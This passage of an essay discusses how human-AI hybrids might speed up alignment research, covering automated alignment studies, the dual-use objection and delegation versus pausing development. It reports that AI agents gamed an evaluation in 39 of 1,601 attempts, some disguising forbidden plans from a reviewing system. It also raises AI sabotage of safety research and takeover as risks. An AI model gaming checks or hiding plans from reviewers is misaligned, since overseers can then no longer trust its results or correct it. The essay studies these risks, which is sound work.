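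Stopping would prolong the present situation only if rivals stopped as well. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is true if its own developers can't control it.

Lasting decisions therefore fall within the cyborg period, but it is less certain that hybrids will make them. A chief executive can ignore both the safety staff and their AI, however good their advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians already choose many of their advisers for loyalty and shared ideology.

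### Directing the extra power towards safety

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, people use sufficiently safe AI to make its successors safe, measure risks better, and hold back development where necessary. The approach works if the safety loop stays ahead of the capability loop or restrains it.

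The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", when AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given people's efforts to prevent it. He isn't sure there will be one, or that it will last long enough to be useful. Late 2026 is a reasonable candidate, since AI can prove major theorems and already contributes to alignment research. But companies have difficulty containing their internal models, which suggests that the sweet spot may end soon.

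Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists applications that people could develop sooner than the market would. Some, such as forecasting systems, help people see dangers coming. Others target a single danger, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a pandemic virus. A third group helps people reach agreements. An AI negotiator could look for a deal that suits every party, and AI inspectors of the kind Shulman proposed could check compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rivals could let AI delegates share confidential information with each other, announce only the final deal and forget the rest.

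Forethought argues that a small head start for such tools can matter a lot when AI is improving fast. In the earlier example, the dangerous AI arrived in nine months and alignment research took 12. If better data and tools made that research three times as fast instead of twice, it would take eight months and come first again. People can gather data, write tests or build an interface for a useful application without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a harmful one often requires agreement. In 2025 Forethought wanted perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk to focus on this work.

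The alignment results of 2026 are the best evidence that people can direct AI's help in this way. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose ten faults, the tests for them and the rules, and AI agents found the fixes. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent in a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten faults, so it provides little evidence about faults that nobody thought to test for.

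Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might succeed.

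Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason for caution even if no agent cheats. The final product of alignment research is a judgement about whether the next model is safe, and nobody can test this directly without releasing a model that might be dangerous. People have to infer safety from indirect evidence, which they often do badly, and agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people overlook.

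Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

Combining the evidence is hard even when every study is sound. Suppose an unsafe model would pass any one safety test 20 per cent of the time. It would pass ten independent tests about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten share a flaw that lets every unsafe model through, its chance of passing them all is about one in 20. Agents built on the same model and using the same methods are quite likely to share such flaws.

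Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of these judgements in the early stages of automation. Later, agents would increasingly assemble the safety case, and people would act more like a funding body assessing a grant. Hybrids have the best chance of improving safety before that change, while the people in them still understand the evidence.

### The dual-use objection

Almost anything that helps alignment researchers think faster will also help other AI researchers. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus admit that this "feels like the weakest link" in their plan. They considered withholding public demonstrations or making their tools awkward for newcomers, but expected these barriers to be least effective for the most useful methods. If the risk became too great, they wanted to restrict access or abandon the project.

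A tool that speeds up both kinds of research equally doesn't change which finishes first, but it shortens the gap between them. If alignment research needs 24 months and building the dangerous AI needs 36, a fourfold speed-up cuts those times to six and nine months. Alignment's lead falls from a year to three months, which may be too little time for companies to adopt the new methods or for governments to require them.

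AI may also speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. Capabilities research relies heavily on trial and error with quick results, which suits AI agents well, while alignment research is more philosophical and gets less feedback. Chen and colleagues worry that some faults will appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them will take much longer. Alignment could then improve steadily but still fall behind capabilities.

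Kees and janus hoped the two kinds of research differed enough to allow tools that help only with alignment. Some of Forethought's suggestions come close to this, such as collecting data specifically on alignment problems. But even these can backfire. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

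The objection applies to fewer cases than it did in 2023. AI companies now use agents throughout their own research, so an alignment researcher who refuses to use them does almost nothing to slow the companies down. The objection is still a good argument against publishing a new method that speeds up all AI research, but a poor one against using existing AI for alignment, which is what most hybrids in the field now do.

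### What would outlast the hybrids

Even if people use a cyborg period well, the value of their work will depend on how much of it lasts without them if AI alone then becomes stronger in every field. One test is to imagine that everyone involved has lost their job. A training method that makes AI honest would still work, but a review board that depends on a company's goodwill probably wouldn't.

The greatest hope is that hybrids solve alignment, because an AI whose goals match people's doesn't need continued human oversight. But the solution also has to hold for the AI's successors. If each generation has an independent 95 per cent chance of passing the right goals to the next, the chance that those goals survive ten generations is about 60 per cent. If each generation's chance is 99 per cent, the figure is about 90 per cent. Ten generations might take only a few years during rapid AI progress.

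Institutions might also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties that countries could build into their automated armies so that neither side could break them. An AI could also preserve a constitution's values by copying them exactly, as printed texts have helped religions survive for centuries. These safeguards could work even if people were no longer useful to the economy, but only if the AI reliably did what its designers intended. They could just as easily make a mistake permanent, since a treaty could remain in force after every country that signed it had come to regret it.

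Critics can reply that hybrids only postpone the loss of human influence, since purely artificial systems may keep growing faster regardless of what people achieved earlier. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI obeys its owner, so solving alignment in that narrow sense would not prevent it.

The objection is strongest against hybrids that only keep people employed. A company that keeps its human reviewers for five more years, and does nothing else with the time, only delays the problem. The delay is much more useful if people use it to change what comes next, for example by giving everyone a lasting claim on the wealth AI produces. Such a claim could still fail if courts and governments no longer needed the public's support. The survival of past treaties is encouraging but weak evidence that the claim would last, because every government that signed them still needed people.

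### Delegating safety work or slowing development

People could use the same period in other ways. They could hand safety work over to AI almost entirely, or slow AI development down.

Delegating alignment research entirely to AI is faster than sharing it between AI and people. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating this research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. If AI could do alignment research ten times as fast as people, full delegation would produce five years' worth of work in six months. A hybrid in which people kept a tenth of the work would produce about 2.6 years' worth, because the agents would have to wait for them. Delegation is also cheap. An agent in the Anthropic study cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

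The extra work is useful only if it is sound. Carlsmith's main objections to relying on AI for safety apply most strongly to full delegation. People may be unable to tell good research from bad, and an AI with the wrong goals could sabotage safety research in particular. An AI capable enough to do all the work might also be capable enough to take over. Even a well-behaved AI could leave people more dependent on it and less able to understand what it does. A hybrid reduces these dangers only if the people in it still direct the work.

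Slowing development gives people more time to understand the work, but it requires cooperation, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. In early 2024 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted to go much further. They thought humanity should first make people more intelligent, for example by uploading them, and only then attempt alignment. That would probably require a global pause lasting many years.

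Carlsmith doubts that anyone could arrange such a long pause, and thinks it is a mistake to give up on AI's help in advance. If companies will accept only a short pause, he suggests saving it for the sweet spot. A six-month pause then could produce several years' worth of human work, compared with six months' worth before AI can help. But waiting is risky, because a company that promises to pause at the last moment may not do so. Earlier pauses could also make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice in arranging them.

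Delegating alignment research to AI can be compatible with slowing AI development. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, urges people to try extremely hard to automate this research but still describes restraint as extremely important, partly because doing the work properly takes time. Checking alone can take years, since one person spending a working day on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would need more than six years. Thirteen people could finish in six months, but the next model might arrive before then.
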